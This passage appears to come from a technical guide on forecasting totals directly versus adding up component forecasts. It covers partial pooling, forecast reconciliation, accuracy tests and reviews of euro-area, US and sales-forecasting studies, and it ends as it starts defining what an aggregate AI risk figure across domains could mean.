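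Take 20 components whose month-to-month carry-over averages 0.5. With 40 months of data, each estimate has a sampling variance of about (1 − 0.5²)/40 = 0.0188. If the 20 estimates have a variance of 0.03, then τ² is 0.0113 and λ is 0.375. A component with an estimate of 0.8 moves to 0.61. With 120 months, λ would be 0.64 and the estimate would move only to 0.69. The expected squared errors of a coefficient are:

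| Data | Separate estimates | One common coefficient | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 0.0188 | 0.0113 | 0.0070 |
| 120 months | 0.0063 | 0.0113 | 0.0040 |

The table does not account for errors in the average and in τ². The error in τ² matters when there are few components, because a variance calculated from five numbers has a standard error of about 70% of its value, compared with about 30% for 20 numbers.

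Partial pooling can improve the forecast of the total much less than it improves the forecasts of the components. If all 20 components have equal weights and are one point above their normal level, the forecast of the total depends only on the sum of the coefficients, and pulling them towards their average leaves that sum unchanged. Partial pooling changes the forecast of the total when the components have moved apart, as when energy prices jump and the others don't. The risk then is that energy really is different and pooling pulls its coefficient the wrong way. The same formula can also be used for failure rates.

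Forecasting models pretrained on large collections of series, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, take pooling further. They can forecast a new series without estimating any coefficients from it, which removes the k/T estimation error for both the total and the parts. Heterogeneity bias remains, because the training series may not resemble the new one. If a model's forecasts are biased in the same direction for many components, the biases add up in the sum.

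### Putting a few components into the model of the total

The equation that Hendry and Hubrich recommend, with past component values in the model of the total, is

Y_t = κY_{t−1} + Σ (φᵢ − κwᵢ) y_{i,t−1} + noise

where κ is the share of the total that carries over to the next month, and φᵢ is the effect of a one-point rise in component i on next month's total. If φᵢ equals κwᵢ, a rise in the component has the same effect as any other rise of the same size in the total, and the component adds nothing to the equation.

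Including a component reduces the expected forecast error if its expected t-statistic is above 1. Let c be the component's true coefficient, V the variance of its movements that the other predictors don't explain, s the noise variance and T the number of observations. Leaving the component out adds c²V to the error variance, and including it adds about s/T. The first is larger than the second when the expected t-statistic is above 1.

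Suppose that a fifth of a surprise in energy prices carries over to the next month, compared with half of a surprise in any other category. With the weights and error sizes of the five euro-area categories used earlier, leaving past energy prices out of an AR(1) of the total raises the error variance by 2.0%, while estimating their coefficient from 120 months of data raises it by 0.8%. Including energy therefore improves the forecast, and would do so with any sample longer than 50 months. But its expected t-statistic is only 1.6, so the usual test, which requires about 2, would drop it in two samples out of three. Energy adds so little because past energy prices already explain 72% of the variation in the past total.

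Besides changing weights, Hendry and Hubrich list three changes that can damage such an equation: in the correlations between components, in the components' effects, and in κ. All but the last favour a model of the total alone. The correlations matter because the equation for the total uses one component partly as a stand-in for another. If two components with equal variances had a correlation of 0.9 during estimation and 0.5 afterwards, omitting one of them would add almost five times as much to the mean squared forecast error, and so would having estimated its coefficient badly. The change doesn't affect whether the component should be included, but it makes a wrong choice add much more error. In their data, the correlation between monthly inflation in industrial goods and in services was 0.61 up to January 1998 and 0.45 once they extended the sample to December 2001.

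They tested the proposal on euro-area inflation over the previous year, estimating each model on data from January 1992 to January 1998 and then adding a month at a time until December 2000. The RMSEs are in percentage points:

| Method | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct AR, lags by the Schwarz criterion | 0.137 | 0.431 | 0.740 |
| Direct AR, lags by the Akaike criterion | 0.139 | 0.404 | 0.921 |
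| Separate ARs for the five categories (Schwarz), added up | 0.139 | 0.478 | 0.880 |
| VAR of the five categories with two lags, added up | 0.151 | 0.670 | 1.402 |
| Total and all five categories, one lag | 0.143 | 0.451 | 0.800 |
| Total, energy and both food categories, one lag | 0.138 | 0.435 | 0.756 |
| Total and categories, terms chosen by the PcGets program | 0.134 | 0.465 | 0.832 |

PcGets starts from a large model and removes the terms that the data don't support. Its model gave the best forecast one month ahead, but by only 2%. At twelve months, the simple direct AR was best, and the PcGets model was 12% worse. The choice of lags mattered more, since the direct AR was 24% worse with Akaike lags than with Schwarz lags. Each horizon had only 36 forecasts, and those for twelve months overlap heavily. Hendry and Hubrich ran no significance tests because such tests are unreliable in samples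 this small.

They attribute the summed forecasts' weak twelve-month results to unexpected shocks that moved several categories in the same direction. Including the three categories reduced accuracy by only 2% at that horizon, much less than adding up separate forecasts did. This matches Lütkepohl's simulations, in which one or two components usually produced most of the gain.

For US inflation, whether adding price categories to the direct AR improved its forecasts depended on how much past data was used. Hendry and Hubrich tested forecasts made from 1997 to 2003, adding one category at a time. At twelve months, all four versions were 2% to 5% worse than the AR with data starting in 1990, but 2% to 11% better with data starting in 1980. They attribute the difference to the 1980s having more variation for the categories to account for. In their 2011 paper, Hendry and Hubrich argue that choosing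 variables carefully, or compressing them, can reduce the losses from estimation and misspecification, and they report that US inflation before and after 1984 supported their theoretical predictions.

### Merging similar components or summarizing them in a factor

Components whose shocks fade at the same rate can share a model, but the forecaster has to find them. Five components can be grouped in 52 ways, and twelve in more than four million. In his work on consumer prices, Cobb narrows the choice by *hierarchical clustering*, which merges the two most similar components, then the next most similar pair, and continues until only the total remains. For twelve components, this leaves twelve groupings to compare, from all twelve kept separate to the total.

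He applied this to quarterly consumer prices in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, each with twelve components. He estimated the models on ten-year windows and forecast one quarter ahead from 2001 to 2015. Besides the correlation of past forecast errors, he tried five measures of similarity, such as closeness in *persistence*, the speed at which shocks fade. For each measure, he either picked one grouping or averaged the forecasts from all twelve. The table gives RMSEs as multiples of the direct forecast's, using an autoregression of order one throughout:

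| Method | France | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve components separately | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Same, with one common factor added to every model | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Groups with similar persistence, chosen by past error | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Average over all groupings by correlated forecast errors | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Grouping by persistence helped in Germany but lost the whole gain from detail in the United Kingdom. Cobb compared 31 combinations of similarity measure and selection rule, so the best result partly reflects luck. A more reliable finding is that averaging over the groupings worked better than choosing the one with the best recent forecasting record. Compared with the best method for each data set, the RMSE was on average 4% to 6% higher with averaging and 8% to 13% higher with choosing, depending on the similarity measure.

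Adding a common factor to each model did not improve on the plain separate models. Hendry and Hubrich instead put factors into the equation for the total, but the results changed sharply over time. For euro-area inflation twelve months ahead, a model with three factors beat the direct AR by 7% when the data ended in 2001, but the same type of model did 30% worse than the direct AR when they extended the data to 2004.

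Their best US result also needs care. At twelve months, a two-factor model estimated from 1990 was 16% worse than the AR, and the same model estimated from 1980 was 23% better. Much of the difference came from the AR, whose RMSE rose from 0.78 to 0.98 points when the estimation sample included the 1980s. The factor model estimated from 1980 had an RMSE of 0.75, only 4% below that of the AR estimated from 1990. A forecaster who compares models on the same sample should also check whether the simple model does better on a shorter one.

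### Averaging the direct and bottom-up forecasts

If two unbiased forecasts of the total have error variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, their simple average has error variance (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)/4. When the variances are equal, averaging reduces the error variance unless the errors are perfectly correlated, but when they differ, the average can be less accurate than the better forecast. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is more accurate than either forecast as long as the weaker forecast's RMSE is no more than 11% above the other's, and at a correlation of 0.95 the limit falls to 2.5%. Direct and bottom-up forecasts miss the same unforeseeable shocks, so their errors are usually highly correlated. The gains from averaging are therefore small, as are the losses when neither forecast is clearly worse.

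If a forecaster averages the direct forecast and the sum of the component forecasts, the components still don't add up to that average. In his work on GDP, Cobb solves this by changing all the forecasts as little as possible, with a larger penalty for changing the more reliable ones. If the direct forecast is 110 and the component forecasts are 60 and 40, equal reliability gives a total of 105, the simple average of 110 and 100. The components rise in proportion, to 63 and 42. If the first component is given four times the reliability of the other forecasts, the components become 60.97 and 42.58, and the total becomes 103.55.

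Cobb combined eight models of GDP for France, Germany and the United Kingdom, each applied to the total, to its production components and to its expenditure components. With equal weights, the combined forecast of the total one quarter ahead had a mean squared error 14%, 5% and 24% below that of a simple benchmark in the three countries respectively. Ordinary averaging gave identical figures, so making the parts consistent with the total did not reduce the total's accuracy. The best single model was slightly more accurate in each country, but he could have identified it only afterwards.

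Babii and colleagues found a similar advantage in their GDP data when they combined a pooled model, the separate country models and a model of the four largest economies. The combination's RMSE was 17% to 31% below the direct model's at every horizon, both before the pandemic and over the full period. The pooled model had done badly before the pandemic. They picked the three models partly because each had done well in some setting, which makes the combination look better than a forecaster could have expected in advance. However, they report similar results for other selections.

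### Reconciling forecasts made at every level

*Reconciliation* generalizes averaging to any number of levels. The forecaster predicts every series, including the totals, then adjusts all the forecasts so that they add up. Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping (2024), in *Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation*, introduce the method with the smallest case, a total T = X + Y, and note that reconciliation tends to be somewhat more accurate than adding up the forecasts of X and Y.

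Let d = T − X − Y be the gap between the three original forecasts. Write v for the variance of a forecast's error and c for the covariance of two errors. The adjusted forecasts are

T* = T − d(v_T − c_TX − c_TY)/D

X* = X + d(v_X + c_XY − c_TX)/D

Y* = Y + d(v_Y + c_XY − c_TY)/D

D = v_T + v_X + v_Y + 2c_XY − 2c_TX − 2c_TY

D is the variance of the gap d. Together, the three adjustments close the gap exactly. This is the *minimum-trace* method, which Shanika Wickramasuriya and colleagues published in 2019. If the original forecasts are unbiased, these formulas minimize the sum of the adjusted forecasts' error variances, which is the "trace" in the name.

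Rob Hyndman and colleagues had proposed a simpler version in 2011. As Cobb explains, it assumes that the forecast errors add up in the same way as the data, so its weights depend only on the structure of the hierarchy. For three series, it divides the gap equally among them. The assumption is awkward, because if the errors added up exactly, so would the forecasts, and there would be nothing to reconcile. The weights can also be extreme. With N components under one total, the method moves the total by d/(N + 1), so with five categories the direct forecast gets five sixths of the weight, regardless of its past accuracy.

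Suppose the forecasts are 110 for the total T, 60 for part X and 40 for part Y, so the forecast of the total exceeds the sum of the parts by 10. Their errors have standard deviations of 4, 3 and 2, respectively. The error for T has a correlation of 0.7 with the error for X and 0.5 with the error for Y, and the errors for X and Y have a correlation of 0.2.

| What the forecaster uses | T* | X* | Y* |
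|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division of the gap | 106.67 | 63.33 | 43.33 |
| Variances only | 104.48 | 63.10 | 41.38 |
| Variances and correct correlations | 104.55 | 62.73 | 41.82 |
| Correlations with T estimated 0.15 too high | 100.00 | 60.00 | 40.00 |
| Same wrong correlations, pulled halfway to zero | 104.39 | 63.04 | 41.35 |

With the correct correlations, the adjusted total has an error variance of 14.04, compared with 16 for the direct forecast and 15.4 for the bottom-up forecast. The simple average of the direct and bottom-up forecasts, 105, has an error variance of 14.05. For a single total with a few components, reconciliation is a weighted average of these two forecasts, and here the best weights reduce the error variance by almost nothing compared with equal weights. Reconciliation mostly improves the component forecasts, which then also use information from the forecast of the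 total.

To use the formulas, the forecaster has to estimate the *covariance matrix* of the forecast errors, which holds all their variances and covariances. In the fourth row of the table, mistakes of 0.15 in two estimated correlations make the direct forecast look useless, and the method discards it. With 36 past forecast errors, an estimated correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.09 and one of 0.5 about 0.13, so mistakes of this size are quite possible.

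The covariance matrix grows quickly with the number of series. The ECB's hierarchy of 21 countries and five categories contains 132 series, including subtotals, and its covariance matrix has 8,778 different entries. If there are fewer past errors for each series than there are series, the estimated matrix has no inverse, which the usual formula for larger hierarchies requires. Hollyman and colleagues point out that a retailer with 100,000 series would need about 40 gigabytes just to store the matrix.

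The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which is partial pooling applied to correlations. The forecaster keeps the variances and pulls every estimated correlation part of the way to zero. In the last row of the table, pulling the correlations halfway to zero brings the result within 0.2 of the correct total. Pulling them all the way gives the second row, which is also close. Hollyman and colleagues go further and describe the correlations through a few common factors. For 1,000 component series and five factors, this takes 6,025 numbers instead of a million.

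Hollyman and colleagues also criticize how forecasters usually estimate the matrix. Most applications use each model's one-step-ahead residuals on the data it was fitted to. This favours models with too many coefficients, which fit the past well but forecast badly. Applications also often use the same matrix for every horizon. Hollyman and colleagues instead estimate the weights from real forecast errors and let them change over time.

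Reconciliation also spreads mistakes. If the direct forecast in the example should have been 100 but someone typed 110, the adjustment raises X by 2.7 and Y by 1.8, even though the three forecasts agreed before the mistake. A forecaster should therefore look for the cause of a large gap before closing it.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it assumes | How much data it needs | How it fails |
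|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Components respond to their predictors in the same way | Few periods, if there are many components | The components differ, and the ones that differ are moving |
| Partial pooling | Coefficients scatter around a common average | Enough components to measure the scatter; five give only a rough figure | It pulls a component that really is different towards the average |
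| Selecting components | A few components hold the useful information, and their weights and correlations stay stable | About 50 months for one component in the energy example; more if it behaves more like the rest | Tests drop useful components or keep useless ones; coefficients change with the weights |
| Grouping | Components in a group have similar dynamics | Enough history to measure similarity; Cobb used ten years of quarterly data | Chance similarities decide the groups, and the best grouping doesn't last |
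| Common factors | A few shared influences drive the components in a stable way | Long histories with enough variation | Extra factors fit noise, or their effect on the total changes |
| Averaging | The forecasts are about equally accurate | None for equal weights, beyond what the forecasts themselves need | One forecast is much worse than the other |
| Reconciliation | The original forecasts are unbiased, and the covariances of their errors are known | A long record of real forecast errors, or shrinkage | Wrong correlations distort the weights, and one bad forecast affects all the others |

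## Testing the choice on past data, and what such tests have found

A forecaster can test several methods by working out how accurate each would have been in the past. Most of the evidence on direct and bottom-up forecasting comes from such tests. They are easy to run, but with a few dozen forecasts they can detect only large differences.

### How to run the test

Suppose the central bank has its 120 months of data and holds back the last 48. The staff fit every method to months 1 to 72, choose the number of lags from those same months, and forecast the next twelve months. Then they add month 73, refit everything and forecast again, and so on to the end of the data. This gives them 48 forecasts one month ahead, 43 six months ahead and 37 twelve months ahead. They compute each method's RMSE separately for each horizon, because the best method for next month may not be the best for next year.

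The estimation sample can grow as the test moves forward, or it can keep a fixed length and drop the oldest month each time. A growing sample reduces estimation error, while a fixed-length one adapts faster after a structural break.

A test on past data is misleading if it uses information from after the forecast date. Statistical offices revise their figures, so *Weigh(t)ing the basket* (Chalmovianský, Porqueddu and Sokol, 2020) used the data sets that European Central Bank staff had at each of 56 forecasting rounds. Component weights can cause the same problem. *Aggregate Density Forecasting from Disaggregate Components Using Large VARs* (Cobb, 2017) tested only forecasts one quarter ahead, because the final weights for later quarters don't exist yet when the forecaster needs them. A forecaster who splits energy into fuels, gas and electricity because the split would have helped in the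 test period is also using information from after the forecast date.

Holding data back also makes large models look somewhat worse than they would be if the bank used them today, because the test estimates them on fewer months. With three lags, the VAR of the five price categories has 16 coefficients per equation and the direct autoregression has 4. If the two models would be equally accurate with known coefficients, the k/T rule implies that estimation makes the VAR's error variance 16% higher than the direct model's at month 72, but only 10% higher with all 120 months.

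### The Diebold-Mariano test

One method will nearly always have a lower RMSE than the other, if only by luck. The usual check is the test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each month in the test period, the forecaster computes

d_t = (error of the direct forecast)² − (error of the bottom-up forecast)²

and divides the average of these differences by its standard error. If the methods are equally accurate in the long run, the ratio should be near zero. A value beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level.

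For forecasts further than one month ahead, the errors overlap. A twelve-month forecast made in January and one made in February miss eleven of the same monthly shocks, so their errors are similar. The standard error has to include the covariances between differences up to h − 1 months apart, where h is the horizon. With few forecasts, the result is still too often significant by chance, and Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed multiplying the ratio by

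√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

where n is the number of forecasts. For 48 forecasts this is 0.99 at one month and 0.76 at twelve.

The test needs an adjustment when one model contains the other, as when the forecaster adds past energy prices to an autoregression of the total. If energy prices are useless, the larger model forecasts slightly worse because it has an extra coefficient to estimate. A test by Todd Clark and Kenneth West corrects for this. It checks whether the extra data would help if the coefficients were known, so it can favour a model whose actual forecasts were less accurate. The uncorrected RMSE matters more for choosing a method to use next month.

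Plotting the running sum of d_t also helps, because it shows whether a few extreme months decided the comparison, as the pandemic quarters did in the GDP test of *Nowcasting and aggregation*.

### What 48 forecasts can detect

Suppose the direct forecast has an RMSE of 0.20 points over 48 months and the bottom-up forecast has an RMSE of 0.19. The average of d_t is then 0.0400 − 0.0361 = 0.0039. If the errors are normally distributed and the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the monthly differences have a standard deviation of about 0.034, so their average has a standard error of about 0.034/√48 = 0.0049. The average is only about 0.8 standard errors from zero, which is far from significant.

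A general formula gives the smallest gap that would be. The logarithm of an RMSE computed from n independent errors has a variance of about 1/(2n). For two methods whose errors have correlation ρ, the covariance of the two logarithms is ρ²/(2n). The percentage gap between the RMSEs therefore has a standard error of about

√[(1 − ρ²)/n]

For 48 forecasts one month ahead:

| Correlation of the two methods' errors | Gap that is just significant | Gap that the test would detect four times in five |
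|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 9% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 6% |

Most of the gaps between direct and bottom-up forecasts in Lütkepohl's simulations were below 5%. With a correlation of 0.95, a forecaster would need about 850 monthly forecasts, or 71 years' worth, to detect a true gap of 3% four times in five.

Differences between the two methods are harder to detect at longer horizons because the forecasts overlap. If monthly shocks are independent and equally large, 48 overlapping forecasts of inflation over the coming year carry about as much information as six independent ones. If the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the gap in accuracy would have to be about 35% to be significant.

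A result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two methods are equally good, because it mostly means the record was too short to tell them apart.

### Choosing the method with the best record

A forecaster with too little data to estimate the models well will usually also have too short a test period to rank the methods reliably by RMSE.

If two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.9 and one method is really 3% more accurate, the worse method will still have the better record about 32% of the time after 48 forecasts one month ahead. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the figure is about 43%, which is close to chance. The table compares two policies, using the method with the better past record and always taking the simple average of both forecasts. It shows each policy's expected RMSE relative to that of the method that is really better.

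| True gap in RMSE | Past winner, 1 month ahead | Past winner, 12 months ahead | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −2.5% |
| 3% | +1.0% | +1.3% | −1.1% |
| 5% | +1.1% | +1.9% | −0.1% |
| 10% | +0.6% | +2.9% | +2.3% |
| 20% | 0.0% | +2.9% | +7.2% |

Averaging the two forecasts works better when the methods are about equally accurate, and choosing the method with the better past record works better when one is much more accurate. At twelve months, averaging is safer unless the true gap in accuracy is well above 10%.

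The more methods a forecaster tries, the more luck contributes to the best one's apparent lead. If ten methods are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the best of them will appear about 7% better than the typical one over 48 forecasts, but that advantage will vanish in later forecasts. This fits Cobb's grouping experiments, in which averaging over all groupings beat picking the one with the best recent record.

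A fixed rule avoids the problem because the forecaster sets it before looking at the results. For example, the central bank could decide to average the direct and bottom-up forecasts. It would drop one of them only if its RMSE is at least 15% higher than the other's at that horizon and the running sum of d_t shows that the gap doesn't come from one episode.

### Adding up countries

In *Macroeconomic Forecasting in the Euro Area* (2001, published in the European Economic Review in 2003), Marcellino, Stock and Watson compared forecasting the euro area directly with forecasting it country by country. They used data on the eleven original members from 1982 to 1997 and tested forecasts from 1993 onwards. The table gives the mean squared error of the summed country forecasts divided by that of the direct forecast. Both forecasts come from autoregressions with two lags.

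| Horizon | Inflation | Unemployment | Industrial production | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 2 quarters | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 4 quarters | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.09 |

The summed forecasts were better in ten of the twelve cases. They were also better in eleven of twelve when prices were modelled differently, and in eight of nine with monthly data. Tests rejected equal coefficients across countries for every variable and model except a VAR for inflation.

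The twelve cases provide less evidence than their number suggests. Marcellino and colleagues warn that they had only 17 forecasts at one quarter ahead and four non-overlapping forecasts at four quarters ahead, so the largest gain, 40% for unemployment, comes from about four independent observations. The three horizons for each variable also share the same history. Because the euro-area totals were built with fixed 1997 weights, the bottom-up forecasts didn't require predicting the weights.

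Richer models did badly. For GDP four quarters ahead, adding up forecasts from country VARs gave 4.5 times the mean squared error of the direct autoregression. This was partly because GDP was unusually stable after 1993. The direct autoregression's RMSE was then about half its full-sample value, which left little for models with more coefficients to explain.

### Adding up price categories

The early studies of euro-area price categories gave less support to adding up forecasts. Hubrich (2005), in *Forecasting euro area inflation*, tried several kinds of model and found that summing category forecasts didn't necessarily help to predict annual inflation twelve months ahead. The likeliest reason, which also explains the weak summed forecasts in her later work with Hendry, is that shocks hit several categories in the same direction, so the errors added up.

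Bermingham and D'Agostino (2010), in *Understanding and Forecasting Aggregate and Disaggregate Price Dynamics*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used euro-area prices from 1996 to 2009, split into 5, 12 or 32 items, and US prices from 1959 to 2009, split into 3, 15, 50 or 169. The test began in 2002 for the euro area and in 1995 for the United States. The table shows the summed forecast's mean squared error divided by that of the direct forecast from the same type of model. The short, middle and long horizons are 1, 6 and 12 months for the euro area and 1, 4 and 8 quarters for the United States.

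| Data and model | Items | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, autoregressions | 5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Euro area, autoregressions | 32 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| United States, autoregressions | 3 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| United States, autoregressions | 169 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| United States, autoregressions with a common factor | 3 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| United States, autoregressions with a common factor | 169 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

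(Their tables call the underlying figures ratios of RMSEs. The text and charts describe mean squared errors, and the size of the benchmark's errors fits that reading. The gaps in RMSE are therefore smaller: 0.56 becomes 0.75.)

US prices move together more than euro area prices do. In the US, one factor explains 85% of the variation in total inflation, and the 169 items have an average correlation of 0.39. Separate autoregressions for each item leave that factor out, so their errors mostly have the same sign. Adding the factor cut the mean squared error of the 169-item sum by a third eight quarters ahead, but that of the direct forecast by only 2%, because the total already contains the factor. In the euro area, one factor explains 37% of the variation in total inflation, the 32 items have an average correlation of 0.11, and adding the factor made almost no difference.

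Bermingham and D'Agostino write that adding up always improved the forecasts once they had the right model. Their own results include an exception, since with plain autoregressions the sums of 50 and 169 US items were both less accurate than the direct forecast at eight quarters. Their significance tests compare each method with a simple benchmark, which assumes that inflation will stay at last year's rate, so they don't show whether the sums were significantly better than the direct forecasts. At seven and eight quarters, this benchmark was more accurate than every US autoregression, summed or direct.

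### The European Central Bank's 2020 study

Chalmovianský and colleagues compared two large models, one containing the five price categories and the other containing total inflation. Both include nine further predictors, such as the oil price, wages and the exchange rate, and both include energy prices. With 14 variables and 13 lags, the category model has 183 coefficients per equation, but the first test forecast used only about 100 months of data. Ordinary least squares would fail with so few observations, so they used *Bayesian shrinkage*, which pulls every coefficient towards a simple starting assumption, here that each series is a random walk.

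For total euro-area inflation between 2005 and 2019, the summed forecasts had RMSEs 2% to 4% lower than the direct ones up to six months ahead, 1% lower at one and two years, and 2% higher at three years. The Diebold-Mariano test found no significant difference at any horizon. With 56 forecasts and errors correlated at 0.95, a gap had to reach about 8% to be significant even at the shortest horizon, so the test was unlikely to detect gaps of this size.

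The design also made the models more alike, because both took the future path of energy prices, the most volatile category, from the staff's projections. The "direct" model thus used both past and projected energy prices, and the test compared how well the models handled the remaining categories.

For single countries, the summed forecasts did much better at short horizons. The table shows how far their RMSEs were below the direct model's (a minus sign means that they were above it):

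| Country | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 62% | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| Spain | 51% | 41% | 13% | 4% |
| Italy | 47% | 35% | 18% | 6% |
| Germany | 27% | 13% | 6% | −1% |
| France | 24% | 14% | 6% | 0% |

The advantage is large at one month and nearly gone at twelve, which is what the theory of stationary series implies.

Chalmovianský and colleagues also scored *density forecasts*, which give a probability for every possible inflation rate instead of a single number. On these, the direct model was significantly better up to 18 months ahead. Giving a margin of error is harder for a bottom-up forecaster, who has to get the correlations between the categories right as well as the forecasts themselves.

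The ranking also changed over time. In five-year windows centred on 2011, the direct model did markedly better than usual because its errors shrank faster after the financial crisis. The gap then closed, so a forecaster who had chosen the direct model based on those five years would have done so just before its advantage ended.

### What happened after the pandemic

The inflation of 2021 to 2023 was a harder test for forecasters. *Forecasting Inflation From Disaggregated Data* (Martínez-Rivera, González-Molano and Caicedo-Garcia, 2025) compared the two approaches for the United States, the United Kingdom and Colombia, at horizons from one to twelve months and with models ranging from autoregressions to random forests. Adding up forecasts of the components was at least as accurate as forecasting the total directly. After the pandemic, it improved forecasts mainly for total inflation in the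 United States and for core inflation, which leaves out volatile prices such as energy, in the United Kingdom.

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) compares a forecast built from individual prices with a model of total inflation alone, and finds that which is better depends on the period. Twelve months ahead, the model of the total was clearly better before 2020, especially in 2018 and 2019. Both methods missed the rise of 2021 and 2022. The forecast from individual prices then did better during the decline of 2023 and 2024, when it predicted a gradual fall while the model of the total predicted that inflation would stay high. Once inflation settled, the model of the total was better again. A forecaster who always switched to the method that had recently done better would have been using the model of the total when inflation began to rise, and would have moved to individual prices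 as their advantage ended.

*Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR* (2025) found a related delay. Its model searches many item-level price series and selects those that have recently helped to predict inflation. The model also missed the rise in mid-2021, and found the useful items only some time later. The delay was longer at longer horizons, because a forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known.

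Detail seems to help most when a large shock spreads through the economy at different speeds. Banbura and colleagues describe this within energy alone, where changes in wholesale prices reach car fuel prices quickly and in full, but reach household gas prices with a delay that depends on regulation and contract rules. A model of the total has only one speed of adjustment for all these prices.

### Sales forecasts

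Evidence from business often concerns the parts rather than the total. In 1992, Byron Dangerfield and John Morris made more than 15,000 two-item totals by pairing monthly series from an earlier forecasting competition. They forecast each total with exponential smoothing, split the forecast between the two items by their past shares, and compared the results with separate forecasts of the items. The separate forecasts were more accurate in most cases, but the comparison measured accuracy for the items, not the total. The pairs were also artificial, so the two series in a pair may have been unrelated.

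Gordon, Morris and Dangerfield (1997), in *Top-Down or Bottom-Up*, found the same for forecasts from statistical models, and added that splitting a total works well when the items in a family are equal in size. This advice, too, is for people who stock products.

The M5 competition of 2020 scored forecasts of both totals and their parts. Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten stores, and thousands of teams forecast the next 28 days. Each team's score averaged its errors at twelve levels, from a single product in one store to all sales together. The organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, included bottom-up and top-down versions of standard methods as benchmarks, and the best of these was bottom-up exponential smoothing.

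The winner also worked bottom-up but pooled the data. He trained models on all the products of a store, on each product category within a store, and on each department within a store, then averaged their forecasts. His overall error was 22% below the best benchmark's. The improvement was only 3% for single products in single stores, but the error for total sales fell by more than half, from 0.43 to 0.20 on the competition's scale. Pooling probably helped the total more because the pooled models picked up influences that all products share, such as holidays and the day of the week, where small errors add up.

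The runner-up pooled by store and then adjusted the product forecasts to agree better with a separate forecast of the higher-level totals. The organisers' main lessons were about pooled training, averaging several models and such adjustments, more than about whether bottom-up or top-down is generally better. The final score rests on a single 28-day period, so it is weak evidence of how stable the ranking at the top level would be.

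### Horizon, sample length and similarity

The table sorts the tests for which the total itself was the target. "Level" means a gap of less than 5% in RMSE.

| Test | History before the first forecast | Components | One month or quarter ahead | About a year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendry and Hubrich, euro-area prices | 6 years | 5 categories | Level | Direct better |
| Bermingham and D'Agostino, euro-area prices | 6 years | 5 to 32 items | Bottom-up better | Bottom-up better |
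| Chalmovianský and colleagues, euro-area prices | 8 years | 5 categories | Level | Level |
| Chalmovianský and colleagues, five countries' prices | 8 years | 5 categories | Bottom-up much better | Level in four countries, bottom-up 6% better in Italy |
| Marcellino and colleagues, euro-area economy | 11 years | 11 countries | Bottom-up better for unemployment, otherwise level | Bottom-up better except for GDP |
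| Bermingham and D'Agostino, US prices | 36 years | 3 to 169 items | Level or bottom-up slightly better | Bottom-up better |

The effect of the horizon is clearest in the country results, where the gain from adding up forecasts shrinks as the horizon lengthens. Chalmovianský and colleagues cite an earlier study by Benalal and others that found the same pattern for the euro area, with summed price categories better at short horizons and the direct forecast better at longer ones. For unemployment, the gain from adding up countries instead grew with the horizon, perhaps because national unemployment rates followed their own lasting trends in the 1990s, but four independent observations are too few to tell.

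Bermingham and D'Agostino's euro-area results probably differ from Hendry and Hubrich's because of the test periods more than the length of the data. In the 2014 journal version of their paper, Bermingham and D'Agostino noted that studies unfavourable to adding up often had short data and few components. But their own euro-area test, like Hendry and Hubrich's, began with six years of data, and their sum of just five categories beat the direct forecast. Hendry and Hubrich tested forecasts for 1998 to 2000, when shocks pushed several categories the same way. Bermingham and D'Agostino's period includes the rise and collapse of oil prices in 2008 and 2009, when a separate energy model could forecast a quick return to normal for energy inflation, while services inflation hardly moved.

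Short samples do hurt the forecasts of large models without shrinkage, as the VARs of Marcellino and colleagues and Lütkepohl's tests show. Separate small autoregressions did well with eleven years of data. Chalmovianský and colleagues found instead that modelling the categories jointly was always better than modelling them separately. Both kinds of model in their study were VARs with the same long list of predictors and strong shrinkage, so the joint model could use the links between categories while shrinkage limited its estimation error.

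As the theory about similarity implies, the US price data also show that a common factor reduces the bottom-up forecast's advantage unless the component models include it. Chalmovianský and colleagues report that Espasa and Mayo-Burgos reached a similar view.

For the central bank, these results support adding up forecasts from small category models for the next few months, especially when energy is moving differently from the other categories. For forecasts a year ahead, they favor neither method, and an equal average of the two is a reasonable default. Forty-eight months of the bank's own forecasts would rarely be enough evidence to change that rule.

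## What a single AI risk figure can mean

A central bank that adds up price forecasts knows what the sum should match, because a statistics office defines total inflation. An AI developer has no such definition of a model's "overall risk". It tests the model one domain at a time, with biology questions in one project and hacking exercises in another, and the results don't share a unit. An overall figure could be the failure rate over all use, the expected harm, the probability that at least one serious harm occurs, or the risk in the worst domain. Only the failure rate and the expected harm are sums, like total inflation.

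### Four meanings and their formulas

Suppose a model is used in N domains. For domain i, let aᵢ be the domain's share of all use, fᵢ the share of those uses in which the model fails, and hᵢ the average harm per failure. Let Aᵢ be the event that the domain produces at least one serious harm within a year, and pᵢ the probability of Aᵢ.

| Meaning of "overall risk" | Formula | Sum over domains? |
|---|---|---|
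| Failure rate over all use | a₁f₁ + … + a_N f_N | Yes |
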